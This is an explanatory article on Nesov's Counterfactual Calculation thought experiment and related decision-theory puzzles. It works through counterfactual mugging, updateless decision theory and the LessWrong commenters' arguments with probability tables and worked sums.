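# Nesov's Counterfactual Calculation problem

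## What does the problem ask, and where did it come from?

Counterfactual Calculation is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Vladimir Nesov posted it on the discussion site LessWrong on 31 January 2011. In the problem, a person gets an answer to a mathematical question from an unreliable calculator, then decides what goes on the answer sheet in the counterfactual situation where the same calculator gave the opposite answer.

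### The test, the calculator and Omega

You are taking a test, and one question is whether Q, a complicated formula that works out to a natural number, is even. You have no reason beforehand to think Q more likely Even than Odd, and you cannot work it out yourself. You have an old calculator that displays the parity of whatever you type in and is right 99% of the time. Its errors are random (Nesov allows them to come from quantum events), so the same formula, typed in on the same occasion, could have produced the other reading. You type in Q and the calculator displays "even". You are now 99% sure that Q is Even, and you write "even" on the test sheet.

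Then Omega appears, a trustworthy and very powerful being that predicts decisions accurately. Omega is a stock figure in these discussions, used to rule out lies and mistaken predictions. It asks you to consider the counterfactual in which you typed in the same formula and the display read "odd". There, Omega will write whatever final answer you now command on the test sheet, regardless of what the person taking the test in that counterfactual would have written. Should you tell Omega to write "even"?

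Nesov regards "odd" as the correct command. The answer "yes" is still appealing because you are 99% sure that Q is Even, and a calculator's error does not change a formula's value.

### What happens on each side

Readers filled the gaps in this description in different ways, and Nesov clarified the wording as they commented. One reader asked whether Omega writes the correct parity of Q. Omega writes whatever you tell it to, whether or not it is correct, and the question on the sheet is about the same Q everywhere.

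Another commenter suspected that the problem confused two interventions, and thought you should say "even" if Omega only altered the display but "odd" if Omega repaired a fault inside the calculator. Under Nesov's rules, Omega doesn't touch any calculator. The actual and counterfactual readings differ because the calculator's errors are random, and every other difference follows from the reading.

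Nesov treats the counterfactual as an event in the probability-theory sense, meaning the set of all possible worlds in which you typed in Q and saw "odd". He does this because we pick out counterfactuals by describing some broad feature of them, and such a description never narrows them down to a single world. Omega writes your answer on the sheet in every world of the set.

A command you give on the "even" side can affect what is written on the sheet on the "odd" side, although no signal passes between them. On the "odd" side, Omega predicts what you would have commanded if you had seen "even" and writes that on the sheet. On the "even" side, Omega only asks the question, and Nesov remarks that a janitor could do this if you trusted him. One reader objected that Omega would have to know in advance what the calculator would display, because otherwise nothing that depended on the reading "even"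 could reach the "odd" side. Nesov disagreed. Omega only needs to know what you would command if the display read "even". That is a fact about how you make decisions, and it holds even in worlds where you never see that reading. Omega doesn't need to know the parity of Q either.

In Nesov's version, the observer who saw "even" controls both sheets, so the observer who saw "odd" has no say. One reader had assumed that Omega treats the two sides alike, letting each observer decide what goes on the other's sheet. Nesov called this an elegant variant of his problem.

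The same reader asked why anyone should care what Omega writes in a situation that did not occur, and why "whatever" was not an acceptable answer. Nesov replied by pointing to his earlier problem, counterfactual mugging. Understanding this reply requires the distinction between updating on what you observe and choosing a policy.

### Updating, and choosing a policy

A prior probability is the weight you give to a possibility before you make an observation. A conditional probability is the weight you give it if the observation turns out a certain way. Before you use the calculator, Even and Odd each have a prior probability of 0.5. The probability that Q is Even and the display reads "even" is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the probability that Q is Odd and the display reads "even" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Once you see "even", you drop the cases with the other reading and rescale the remaining two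 so that they add up to 1. The probability of Even becomes 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99, which is the 99% in the story. Replacing the prior with this conditional probability is called updating.

The usual way to make a decision is to update on the evidence and then take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its updated probability. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, calls this "naive decision theory" and contrasts it with updateless decision-making, which evaluates policies. A policy is a complete rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. According to AlephNeil, updateless decision-making consists only of scoring every policy by the prior probabilities, choosing the best one, and following it whatever you observe.

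Despite the name, an "updateless" agent can respond to evidence, because its policy may prescribe different actions after different observations. Wei Dai, who turned the idea into a theory in 2009, illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws one ball after another while an agent states the probability that the next will be red. The policy with the best average score gives the number of red balls left divided by the total number left: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent who updated would give the same figures.

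In everyday problems, then, the two procedures give the same result. According to AlephNeil, they can give different results when a player forgets what happened earlier in the game, or when the world contains what he calls "telepathic robots". These are mechanisms whose behaviour depends on what you would do in some situation, whether or not you are ever in it. Omega on the "odd" side is one such mechanism.

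### Counterfactual mugging

In the earlier problem, which Nesov set out in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails, then asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You had never heard of the arrangement, and you will never meet Omega again.

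After the toss, paying looks absurd. The coin has landed, you are $100 poorer if you pay, and nothing comes back. An agent who updates gives heads a probability of zero and keeps the money. Before the toss the sum looks quite different. A policy of refusing brings in nothing either way, while a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have bound yourself to pay, for instance by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for refusing. Nesov rules that out by having you learn of the deal only after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, so that readers who believe every quantum event happens both ways can't say that another self really does collect the $10,000. The benefit is then purely counterfactual, and Nesov asks whether giving up the $100 for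 it still counts as winning.

The most common defence of paying in the comments is that if Omega came to you after heads and said you would have received $10,000 had you been someone who pays after tails, you would certainly wish you were such a person. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when the time comes. The reply was that the chances are no longer equal, because you already know you are on the losing side. Neither argument seems likely to persuade the other side, since one uses the prior probabilities and the other the updated ones, and the dispute is over which to use. The case does show a mismatch within the two common decision theories, which the LessWrong wiki's entry *updateless decision theory* calls "dynamically inconsistent" here. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be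 evidence for, both favour agreeing to the deal if asked before the coin toss and refusing once the coin has landed.

One could also accept the method but dispute the numbers. Suppose there is another being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Nothing in Nesov's story gives you a reason to expect No-mega, so his answer still holds. But the $4,950 figure depends on a particular prior, and an updateless agent with a strange enough prior would refuse to pay.

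Even without No-mega, it is fair to ask where the prior comes from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the two 0.5s to the state of knowledge of someone who has heard about the game but not how the coin fell. The corresponding person in the calculator problem is the test-taker who has read the question but not yet typed in the formula.

### From the mugging to updateless decision theory

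Nesov published counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and Wei Dai's theory followed on 13 August. A commenter on Nesov's post recalled that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case from Joshua Von Korff in 2007. Gary Drescher, who had argued for a comparable sacrifice in his book *Good and Real*, said Nesov's version made the point more clearly than his own.

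Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere, and uncertainty about the universe as weights over many such programs. Returning Y on input X determines what happens wherever a program calls S with that input or runs something logically equivalent to S, as a good predictor does. S chooses the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs, never updating their weights. Programs that never call S with input X, and do not otherwise depend on its answer, come out the same whatever S returns, so S can ignore them without first setting their weights to zero.

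The mugging is Dai's first example. The AI starts with $100. If it is an agent that pays, it ends with nothing on one result of the toss and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, which is $4,950 less than the average for paying, the same difference Nesov gives.

The name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later. In the discussion under his post, Dai credited Nesov with solving the mugging without updating, and said that he himself had only understood Nesov's idea and made it easier to follow. Nesov replied that he had been arguing for the approach for months and had built the mugging specifically to show where it applies. Yudkowsky welcomed the theory and immediately asked whether it would still work if the coin were a digit of pi.

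The idea was already familiar on the site when the calculator problem appeared. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), had explained it again eleven weeks earlier in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. In his version, you assign weights to the possible universes once, never change them, and choose whatever makes the weighted sum of results largest. He told a puzzled reader that such an agent does not "even notice" that it is in the universe where the coin came up tails.

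### What Nesov wanted to know

Counterfactual Calculation takes its structure from Counterfactual Mugging, in which you make a choice in one outcome of a random event and a predictor acts on that choice in the other. It leaves out the money, so answering "even" costs you no more than answering "odd". Unlike the mugging's coin, which lands differently in the two branches, the formula Q has the same parity in both, and only the calculator's report of it varies.

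The problem was supposed to be easy for readers familiar with UDT. Nesov called finding the answer "just an exercise" and left the solution out of the post because he expected someone to supply it. But commenters spent much of the discussion working out what the problem was. One asked how many of those who had replied seemed to have understood the question. He or she had at first suspected a hoax like that of Alan Sokal, the physicist who got a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal in 1996. Nesov conceded that including the solution might have prevented some of the trouble.

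Nesov's own question was about knowledge. He says that after you glance at the display, there is "a very salient sense" in which you know the answer, and most reasoning about the world relies on knowledge gained this way. Yet this knowledge seems to fail when you apply it to the worlds where the display read "odd", while a proof that Q is Even would not obviously fail there. An updateless theorist can reply that the reading never gave you knowledge, or did so only in the sense that you should bet a certain way. Nesov anticipates this reply in the post and finds it insufficient because it doesn't explain the feeling of knowing.

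## What should you tell Omega to write?

You should tell Omega to write "odd". You can check this by listing the four combinations of true parity and calculator reading, assigning each its prior probability, and working out what gets written on the sheet in each case. You write "even" yourself when the calculator shows "even", and Omega writes whatever you command when it shows "odd".

| Parity and reading | Prior probability | Sheet if you command "odd" | Sheet if you command "even" |
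|---|---|---|---|
| Even, "even" | 0.495 | "even", correct | "even", correct |
| Odd, "even" | 0.005 | "even", wrong | "even", wrong |
| Odd, "odd" | 0.495 | "odd", correct | "even", wrong |
| Even, "odd" | 0.005 | "odd", wrong | "even", correct |

Commanding "odd" makes the sheet correct with probability 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99, while commanding "even" makes it correct with probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.50. The rows with an "even" reading add 0.495 to both totals, because your command doesn't affect those sheets. The difference comes entirely from the rows with an "odd" reading, where Odd is 99 times as likely as Even.

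This sum gives you no reason to distrust your own display. If you wrote "odd" on your own sheet, the total would be 0.50 with the command "odd" and 0.01 with the command "even". The best policy is to write on each sheet whatever the calculator beside it displayed.

The best command depends on q, the prior probability that Q is Even, and r, the probability that the calculator is right. If you command "odd", every sheet matches its own calculator, so the sheet is correct with probability r. If you command "even", every sheet has "even" written on it, which is correct with probability q. So "odd" is the better command whenever r is greater than q. If q is 0.5, a calculator that is right 51% of the time is good enough. But if you had reason, before using the calculator, to think Q more than 99% likely to be Even, you should command "even". The case for "odd" therefore depends on Nesov's remark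 that you have no such reason.

### How commenters reached "even", "odd" and a tie

One commenter thought the problem easy and answered "even". The commenter argued that Q is most likely Even, so in the counterfactual the calculator has most likely made an error, and you would want Omega to correct it. This argument uses only the posterior odds (the odds after you have seen your display), which are 99 to 1 for Even.

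The argument leaves out how often the calculator displays "odd" under each parity, which is 1% of the time if Q is Even and 99% of the time if Q is Odd. Multiplying the posterior odds by these chances gives (99 × 1) to (1 × 99), a tie. Another commenter weighed the command "even" in this way. It is 99% likely to help, but only in one world out of every hundred, and 1% likely to do harm, but in the other ninety-nine. The commenter broke the tie by risk aversion, preferring the certainty that a small share of worlds would go wrong to an equally small chance that all of them would, and so still answered "odd".

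If you start instead from the prior odds, which are even, and multiply by the same chances, you get (0.5 × 0.01) to (0.5 × 0.99), or 99 to 1 for Odd. These are the "odd" rows of the table. The commenter shokwave reached the same answer informally. In the counterfactual, you are looking at either an Even world with a wrong calculator or an Odd world with a right one. Both parities were equally likely, and right calculators outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so the person in that world should write "odd". Shokwave argued that what you saw on your own display is irrelevant because the word "counterfactual" screens it off.

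Shokwave also considered the tie, and tentatively rejected it. Letting the two readings cancel treats the situation as if you had typed in the formula, seen "even", pressed the button again and seen "odd", which would give you two pieces of evidence about Q. But the calculator gives only one reading in each world, and Omega's question about the other reading is not a second press of the button.

Starting from the posterior odds raises a further difficulty. Nesov pointed out that the weight you need is the probability that Q is Odd and the display reads "odd", and that it makes no sense to condition this probability on the display reading "even". Strictly, every world with an "odd" reading then has probability zero, so an agent who updated completely would have no reason to prefer either command. To get the answer "even", you have to apply the 99% from your update to worlds that the same update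 has ruled out.

One commenter used the right weights but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Your command matters only where the calculator shows "odd", which is 99% likely if Q is Odd and 1% likely if it is Even. The commenter inferred from this that being told "even" is evidence that Q is Odd. If it were, you should also write "odd" on your own sheet, and the sum shows that you shouldn't.

### The calculation in UDT 1.1

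The formal version came from Tyrrell McAllister, who applied a later form of Wei Dai's theory called UDT 1.1. The original theory looks for the best output on the input received, whereas UDT 1.1 looks for the best policy, as McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, explains in more exact terms than Dai had used. A policy is now a function f from inputs to outputs. Besides Dai's list of possible world-programs, the algorithm needs the execution histories each might produce, an execution history being a record of what happens when the program runs. Write E for a sequence that gives one history to each program. A utility function U says how good E is. A "mathematical intuition" M says how probable E would be if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of f is then

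EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the sequences E. The algorithm finds the f with the highest EU before it looks at its input, and then returns what that f prescribes for the input it has received. McAllister notes that Dai does not say precisely how the mathematical intuition works. In the calculator problem it has only to supply a few probabilities that the story already gives.

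McAllister's solution, posted in the comments, has 100 world-programs. The calculator is right in 99 of them and wrong in one, and utility is the number of programs in which the test sheet ends up correct. He compares two policies. Both write the calculator's answer on your own sheet, but one tells Omega to copy that answer onto the sheets where the calculator disagreed, and the other tells Omega to write the opposite there. He assumes that Omega is as likely to put the question where the calculator is right as where it is wrong. Then

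- copying your answer scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50;
- writing the opposite scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 99 = 99.

Nesov accepted the results but questioned the 50% probability, since Omega asks on the "even" side, where the calculator is right in 99% of the worlds. McAllister replied that the problem contains two kinds of probability. The 99% is a proportion of world-programs, while the 50% is uncertainty about whether Q is Even, a mathematical fact that is the same in all of them. If Q is Even, the calculator shows "even" in the 99 programs where it works, and if Q is Odd, it shows "even" in the one where it is faulty. So the calculator is right where Omega asks the question if and only if Q is Even, and the agent gives that a probability of 0.5.

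Nesov still thought world-programs were a poor model of possible worlds, since one program could run through the outputs of all the others. He thought execution histories should represent possible worlds instead. McAllister then rewrote the problem with a single world-program. The calculator is right with probability 0.99, each reading has probability 0.5, and the two are independent. The results are again 0.50 for commanding "even" and 0.99 for commanding "odd". He called the change a rearrangement of terms, and it does not affect which command to choose.

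### What if Omega had visited a world at random?

The commenter FAWS argued at length with Nesov for the tie. FAWS began from a point Nesov accepts, that Q has the same parity in every world, so if the calculator is right on one side, it is wrong on the other. FAWS then supposed that Omega picks one of the possible worlds at random, asks the person there for a command, and carries it out wherever the calculator gave the other reading. Whatever the parity of Q, the calculator has a 99% chance of being right in the world Omega visits.

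FAWS offered an equivalent game. An urn holds 99 white balls and one black one, and you want as many white balls as possible. You may draw a ball and have all balls of the other colour changed to match it, but you have to decide before you draw. If you leave the urn alone, you have 99 white balls. If you draw, you have a 99% chance of 100 white balls and a 1% chance of none, for an average of 99 again. You can work this out without seeing a calculator, which FAWS took as proof that the argument did not depend on the reading "even".

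Shokwave objected by supposing that Fermi and von Neumann had worked out the parity of Q long ago and locked the answer in a safe. You see "even", conclude that an "odd" reading would be one of the calculator's rare errors, and want Omega to write "even" there. Someone who sees "odd" reasons the same way and wants Omega to write "odd" where you are. You are each other's counterfactual, and the answer in the safe is the same for both of you, yet each of you tries to correct the other. FAWS could accept all of this. If Omega visits worlds at random, it will usually visit the person whose calculator is right.

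When Nesov asked for the sum in symbols, FAWS gave 99 to both the policy of leaving the other sheet alone and the policy of replacing its answer. Nesov agreed with the first figure but calculated 50 for the second. FAWS's formula gave the full score for writing "odd" everywhere if Q was Odd, although the command under discussion was "even". FAWS explained that the policy was to fill in "whatever the calculator in the world Omega appeared in showed", which might be either reading. But in Nesov's problem Omega asks only where the reading is "even", so this policy always puts "even" on the sheet. Nesov added that if Omega might ask on either side, the model has to include the probability of its doing so.

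FAWS had already dealt with the case in which Omega comes only to "even" worlds. There would then be a 50% chance that the command affects 1% of all worlds and a 50% chance that it affects 99% of them. Commanding "even" gains one world in a hundred if Q is Even and loses 99 if Q is Odd. The average loss is 49, which is the difference between Nesov's 99 and his 50. So FAWS and Nesov agree about the arithmetic once they agree about when Omega appears, which Nesov's original story could leave a reader unsure about.

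Several commenters asked what rule Omega was following. One of them, nshepperd, looked at the problem from before the calculator is used and let p be the probability that Omega asks its question on the side where the calculator is correct. If you tell Omega to write what your own display shows, every sheet is correct when your display is correct and wrong when it isn't, so the score is p. If you tell it to write what the other display shows, every sheet matches its own calculator, so the score is 0.99. You should override the other display only if p is greater than 0.99.

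| When Omega asks | Score for the other display's reading | Score for your own display's reading | Better command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the display reads "even" (Nesov) | 0.99 | 0.50 | "odd" |
| On both sides, each person commanding the other's sheet (prase) | 0.99 | 0.01 | the other display's reading |
| On the side with the correct reading, with probability p (nshepperd) | 0.99 | p | your own reading only if p > 0.99 |
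| In a world picked at random (FAWS) | 0.99 | 0.99 | neither |

In FAWS's case, p is 0.99, because a world picked at random has a working calculator 99% of the time. Overriding the other display stops being a mistake at exactly that value. In Nesov's problem, p is 0.5, because the "even" side has the correct reading only if Q is Even. It would also be 0.5 if Omega tossed a fair coin to choose between the two displays. The tie requires Omega to choose worlds in proportion to how common they are, so being unsure which side Omega would visit isn't enough.

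The commenter prase had in mind the symmetric version, in which both observers get a command. The tempting answer does worst in this version. If both people pass on their own readings, each sheet receives the opposite of what its own calculator displayed and is correct 1% of the time. Fixed commands of "even" or "odd" score 50%. When Nesov explained that his own problem was not symmetric, prase recalculated, got 0.5 for every strategy and asked whether any could do better. This calculation seems to have assumed that Omega steps in whenever Q is Odd, but Omega should step in whenever the display reads "odd". With the correct rule, the command "odd" scores 0.99.

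### Fixing an observation without updating on it

FAWS's second objection doesn't depend on where Omega goes. Nesov treats the reading "even" as part of the problem statement, but then calculates with the 50% that held before anyone saw it. FAWS called this a misapplication of UDT, because an ideal updateless agent holds no observation fixed, and if you do hold one fixed you have to update on it. Otherwise, you could make an updateless analysis fail on any problem by writing an observation into the description.

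Nesov asked for an example, and FAWS gave him an urn. It holds either 90% red balls and 10% blue or 90% blue and 10% red, and the two are equally likely. You have drawn a red ball and put it back. If you draw again, you get 1 unit of utility for the same colour and lose 2 for the other. Someone who fixes the colour as red but ignores what the red ball says about the urn will give red and blue equal chances, and expect

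0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

That person would refuse to draw. But the red ball makes it 90% likely that the urn is mostly red, so the chance of red on the next draw is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The correct expected value of drawing is 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.46, so you should draw.

The example shows a mistake, but an updateless agent need not make it. The prior probability of drawing red twice is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The prior probability of red and then blue is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Drawing again after a red ball therefore contributes 0.41 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.23 to the value of a policy. This is half the updated figure of 0.46, because the first ball is red half the time, and both figures favour drawing again. The −0.5 comes from adding up the probabilities of events that leave out the first draw. Nesov's sum for the calculator avoids this mistake because each of its four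 terms includes a reading.

Nesov granted that he was not applying the theory strictly, because a strict application would have to consider every possible thought experiment at once, and discussing any one of them requires limiting which possibilities to consider. He said the error in FAWS's example came from treating something as fixed when it is not. FAWS accepted this "for a sufficiently wide sense of not fixed", but replied that in that sense, Omega's offer to replace "odd" answers with "even" ones, rather than the reverse, is not fixed either.

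FAWS also proposed a rule for telling when an update is safe. Under this rule, you split the algorithm's input into a part that is the same every time anything runs the algorithm and a part that varies, then update on the constant part in the ordinary way. In Nesov's problem the input "even" looks constant, because nobody asks the person who saw "odd". But when the display shows "odd", Omega has to predict what you would command after seeing "even", and in Dai's theory an accurate prediction counts as running the algorithm on that input. The input "even" therefore occurs in every world, so updating on it rules nothing out. The probability of Even stays at 0.5, and FAWS's own rule gives the command "odd".

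## Why does the calculator reading stop counting in the counterfactual?

Commanding "odd" gets the sheet right 99% of the time, while commanding "even" gets it right only half the time. There is still a good argument for "even", and the arithmetic alone doesn't show where it goes wrong. The argument is that Q has the same parity in the actual world and the counterfactual, and you have strong evidence that it is Even, so a calculator that displays "odd" has very probably made a mistake.

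### Two ways to suppose that the display reads "odd"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) distinguishes indicative from subjunctive conditionals, using a pair of examples from the philosopher Ernest Adams. The indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. The subjunctive "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as we know, false, because Oswald acted alone. In both cases we suppose that Oswald is innocent, but we judge the first while still taking it as known that Kennedy was killed, and the second by considering what would have happened without Oswald's shot.

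The encyclopedia does not discuss Nesov's problem, but the calculator produces a similar pair of conditionals. Before looking at the display, you can say "if it reads 'odd', Q is probably Odd". After seeing "even", you can say "if it had read 'odd', Q would still have been Even". Both are reasonable. The first expresses the 99% conditional probability of Odd given an "odd" reading. The second relies on the display depending on Q and not the reverse.

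An example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser works the same way as the second sentence. You decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says you would have won if you had bet. Your friend keeps the result of the toss fixed because a bet would not have changed it, just as a different display would not have changed the parity of Q.

The argument for "even" relies on the subjunctive sentence, and someone who has seen "even" can be 99% confident of that sentence. But Omega will write your answer in every world where the display reads "odd", and Nesov picks out those worlds by the reading alone. He says that Q is the same on both sides, but not that it is Even. To choose an answer for the sheets in all those worlds, you need the probability that Q is Odd given the reading "odd", which the indicative sentence gives.

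Subjunctive sentences don't always favour "even". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorothy Edgington observed that some of them describe what the evidence used to support. For example, if the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones before arresting Oswald, the director, asked why Jones was brought in, could truthfully say "if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones". Adams turned a similar idea into a rule. How far you can assert a subjunctive conditional depends on the probability you gave its second half, supposing the first, before you learned that the first was false. For "if the display had read 'odd', Q would have been Even", that probability is 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so Adams's rule favours "odd".

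But his rule handles Morgenbesser's coin badly. Before the toss, a bet on heads had only a 50% chance of winning, yet your friend's remark sounds plainly true. Ordinary English allows both readings, so we can't work out what to tell Omega from the word "counterfactual" alone. The answer follows from Nesov's definition of the counterfactual as a set of worlds.

### Did Omega change the display or repair the calculator?

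In his only comment in the 2011 thread, Slepnev suspected Nesov of confusing two interventions. He asked where the counterfactual world diverges from the actual one, and answered "even" for a changed display and "odd" for a repaired calculator.

Both answers are right for the cases he describes. A display that Omega has altered is no evidence about Q, so your original reading is still your only evidence, and it makes Even 99% likely. This supposition is purely subjunctive, because it changes one late event and leaves everything before it alone. A repair would instead mean that your own calculator had made an error, so Q would certainly be Odd.

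In Nesov's problem, Omega does neither. The "odd" reading comes from the same kind of random process as yours and is just as reliable. You should therefore command "odd" without supposing that your own calculator was wrong, which is what you suppose in Slepnev's second case.

### Cutting the link between Q and the display

The commenter lukstafi tried a more formal approach, based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the general method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, you list the relevant variables and draw an arrow from each one to those that depend on it. To suppose that a variable had a different value, you delete the arrows leading into it, set it to the new value, and recalculate whatever depends on it. In Nesov's problem, arrows run from the parity of Q and the random error to the display, and from the display to the test sheet.

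On lukstafi's reading, Q causes the calculator's answer, so setting that answer by hand breaks the connection between them. The display is then not evidence about Q in the counterfactual, which leaves you at 50/50 with no reason to prefer either command. For contrast, lukstafi imagined a second formula R, about as complex as Q and drawn from a class of pairs whose values are 90% correlated. Neither formula causes the other, so there is no causal link to break, and supposing a value for R does give you evidence about Q.

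However, deleting the arrows gives 50/50 only if you also set aside the actual reading, "even". The method changes only the chosen variable and whatever depends on it, so Q keeps its actual parity. If you keep the reading as evidence, Even is 99% likely, as in Slepnev's first case. Neither version yields Nesov's answer, because both discard the information that a display of "odd" is usually right.

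lukstafi noticed the mismatch and suspected that the problem had drifted from a "counterfactual" to a "conditional" interpretation, one that leaves every dependency in place. That describes Nesov's calculation well.

Nesov objected that Pearl's approach stops at explicit definitions and so explains little about what counterfactuals are. He thought two facts should count as independent when you can't infer anything about one from the other. This is a matter of logic, and he thought causal diagrams overlooked such points. But he called even this criterion "shaky" here, because the puzzle puts the nature of logical knowledge in doubt. He had no finished formal method to replace Pearl's.

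### Would a coin do as well as a formula?

McAllister asked whether the mathematics mattered. In his version, you shake a sealed box with a loose coin inside and set it on a table. The test question is whether the coin landed heads. Your scanner, which reads the coin through the box and errs at random 1% of the time, displays "heads". Omega then asks what to write in the counterfactual where the coin landed the same way but the scanner displayed "tails".

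Nesov saw no relevant difference. He said you could put Q in the box and treat the person who types it into a calculator as part of the scanner. Another commenter used the coin to identify the faulty step in the argument for "even". You know that the coin landed the same way in both worlds, but this doesn't entitle you to consider only worlds where it landed heads. Without that restriction, you can't conclude that the other scanner made one of its rare errors.

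Nesov chose a formula to compare observational knowledge, which comes from looking at something like a display, with logical knowledge, which comes from reasoning. People usually think logical knowledge applies to mathematical statements wherever they come up. With a mathematical question, you can replace the calculator with a proof and see whether the proof does any better. McAllister pointed out that a coin and two scanners of different reliability would produce the same structure. Nesov replied that he wanted to show that "a magical kind of knowledge certified by proofs" presumably wouldn't help.

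### Counterfactual Proof

One commenter joked that the sensible thing was to work out the real answer with pen and paper. Nesov developed this into a variant he called "Counterfactual Proof". Suppose you have used a method that is wrong once in a trillion times, and it gave "even". In the counterfactual, you have only an old calculator that is wrong once in ten times, and it displays "odd". According to Nesov, if you reason updatelessly, you should still follow the old calculator.

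As before, start with equal chances for Even and Odd, and assume that the parity of Q has no influence on which method you use. Among the worlds where you have only the calculator, the two ways of getting "odd" have these probabilities:

- Q is Odd and the calculator is right: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45;
- Q is Even and the calculator is wrong: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Odd is nine times as likely, so the command "odd" gets 90% of these sheets right and "even" gets 10%.

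This is a more severe test than the original problem because the two ways of reasoning now disagree about as strongly as they can. In the original, the two readings were equally reliable, so anyone who treated them as two pieces of evidence about Q would find Even and Odd equally likely. Here, the same person would multiply odds of about a trillion to one for Even by odds of one to nine, and still favour Even by more than 100 billion to one.

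Such a good method doesn't help because of what Omega predicts. Suppose Q is Odd and the old calculator correctly displays "odd". If you had used the careful method there, it would almost certainly have given "odd" too. But Omega writes what you would have commanded after getting "even", a result the method would hardly ever produce for that Q. Omega writes your command on the sheet whether Q is Even or Odd, so the command carries no information about Q.

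Suppose instead that Omega worked out what your careful method would give in each of these worlds and wrote that. The sheets would then be wrong only one time in a trillion. In the counterfactual, you can use the method's accuracy if Omega applies the method to Q, but not if it only predicts how you would respond to one fixed result.

### Does knowledge apply only where you got it?

Nesov generalized from the variant: "Knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it". "Event" again means a set of possible worlds, here the worlds where you obtained the result. He thought his conclusion held even for logical knowledge, because you can never be absolutely sure of a proof.

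One way to test this is to move the careful work to the day before. You work on Q at home and get "even", and on the day of the test the old calculator also displays "even". Omega asks about the worlds where you got the same result from the same work at home, but the old calculator then displayed "odd". The probability of Even together with those two results is about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of Odd together with them is 0.5 × 0.000000000001 × 0.9, which is less than one in a trillion, so you should command "even". The same result from the same method didn't help in Counterfactual Proof, and the only difference is that the worlds Omega asks about here include it.

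This supports Nesov's suggestion, provided the event covers every world where you got the result, including those where later evidence went against it. It may also partly explain why a proof feels as if it holds everywhere, since people who imagine things going differently usually imagine still having the proofs they have already found. One commenter answered Nesov's question similarly, saying that Omega could have specified a counterfactual where the reading was as usable as in your own world, most obviously by stating this explicitly.

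A commenter called Perplexed replaced the calculator with a theorem prover that has been reliable so far. You ask it to prove that Q is Even, and it displays "Working" for an unpredictable time before displaying "Proven" or "Disproven". You plan to guess if there is no result after five minutes. After four minutes it displays "Proven", and you write "even". Omega then asks what to write in the counterfactual where the prover still displays "Working" after five minutes.

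Nesov answered that Omega should write whatever you would have written without a result. With equal prior chances, that makes the two commands equally good. He is right if the prover is as likely to run out of time on an Even formula as on an Odd one. If disproofs usually took longer than proofs, the lack of a result would be some evidence for Odd, and you should command "odd". The tie also removes the conflict in the calculator problem, because acting on your proof and commanding "even" is as good by the prior probabilities as commanding "odd".

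Perplexed then proposed a harder case, with another counterfactual in which a black swan flies in through the window after four and a half minutes and the prover displays "Disproven". Perplexed suggested that either arithmetic is inconsistent, the prover is unreliable, or Omega is playing games. Nesov ruled out the last possibility because Omega doesn't lie. If the prover is unreliable in the counterfactual, it is equally unreliable on your side, and the original solution applies, so you should command "odd".

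Perplexed concluded that the two of them saw no practical difference between facts that could have been otherwise, like a calculator's error, and facts that couldn't, like the parity of Q. Perplexed explained this by saying that we can only suppose observations to have been different, and that no observation is strong enough to justify telling Omega that its counterfactual is impossible. Nesov rejected the first claim because he thought Omega could also ask about worlds where Q itself is Odd.

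### Is a proof just another display?

McAllister doubted that there was any separate logical knowledge to test. Suppose the question were whether 2 + 2 is even. You might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or go through a proof in your head and check each line. Either way, he argued, you are relying on your brain, which is an imperfect calculator. So he thought that if your counterfactual self had worked the question out and reached the opposite conclusion, you should want that conclusion on the counterfactual sheet.

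McAllister's conclusion holds only if your counterfactual self has nothing but today's answer to go on. If he had done the same sums as you for years and made a mistake only today, those earlier sums would be part of the counterfactual, and they would be evidence for writing "even" on his sheet too. This condition doesn't affect McAllister's broader point, since the earlier sums were also done by a fallible brain.

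Nesov agreed "in some sense", but replied that you still need some particular reasoning procedure to think about how your methods might fail. He placed logic at the level where you simply carry out that procedure. In the calculator problem, you can treat the parity of Q as uncertain and compare 0.495 with 0.005. You could then check that comparison, but the check would be another calculation, and at some point you have to act on a result without checking it again.

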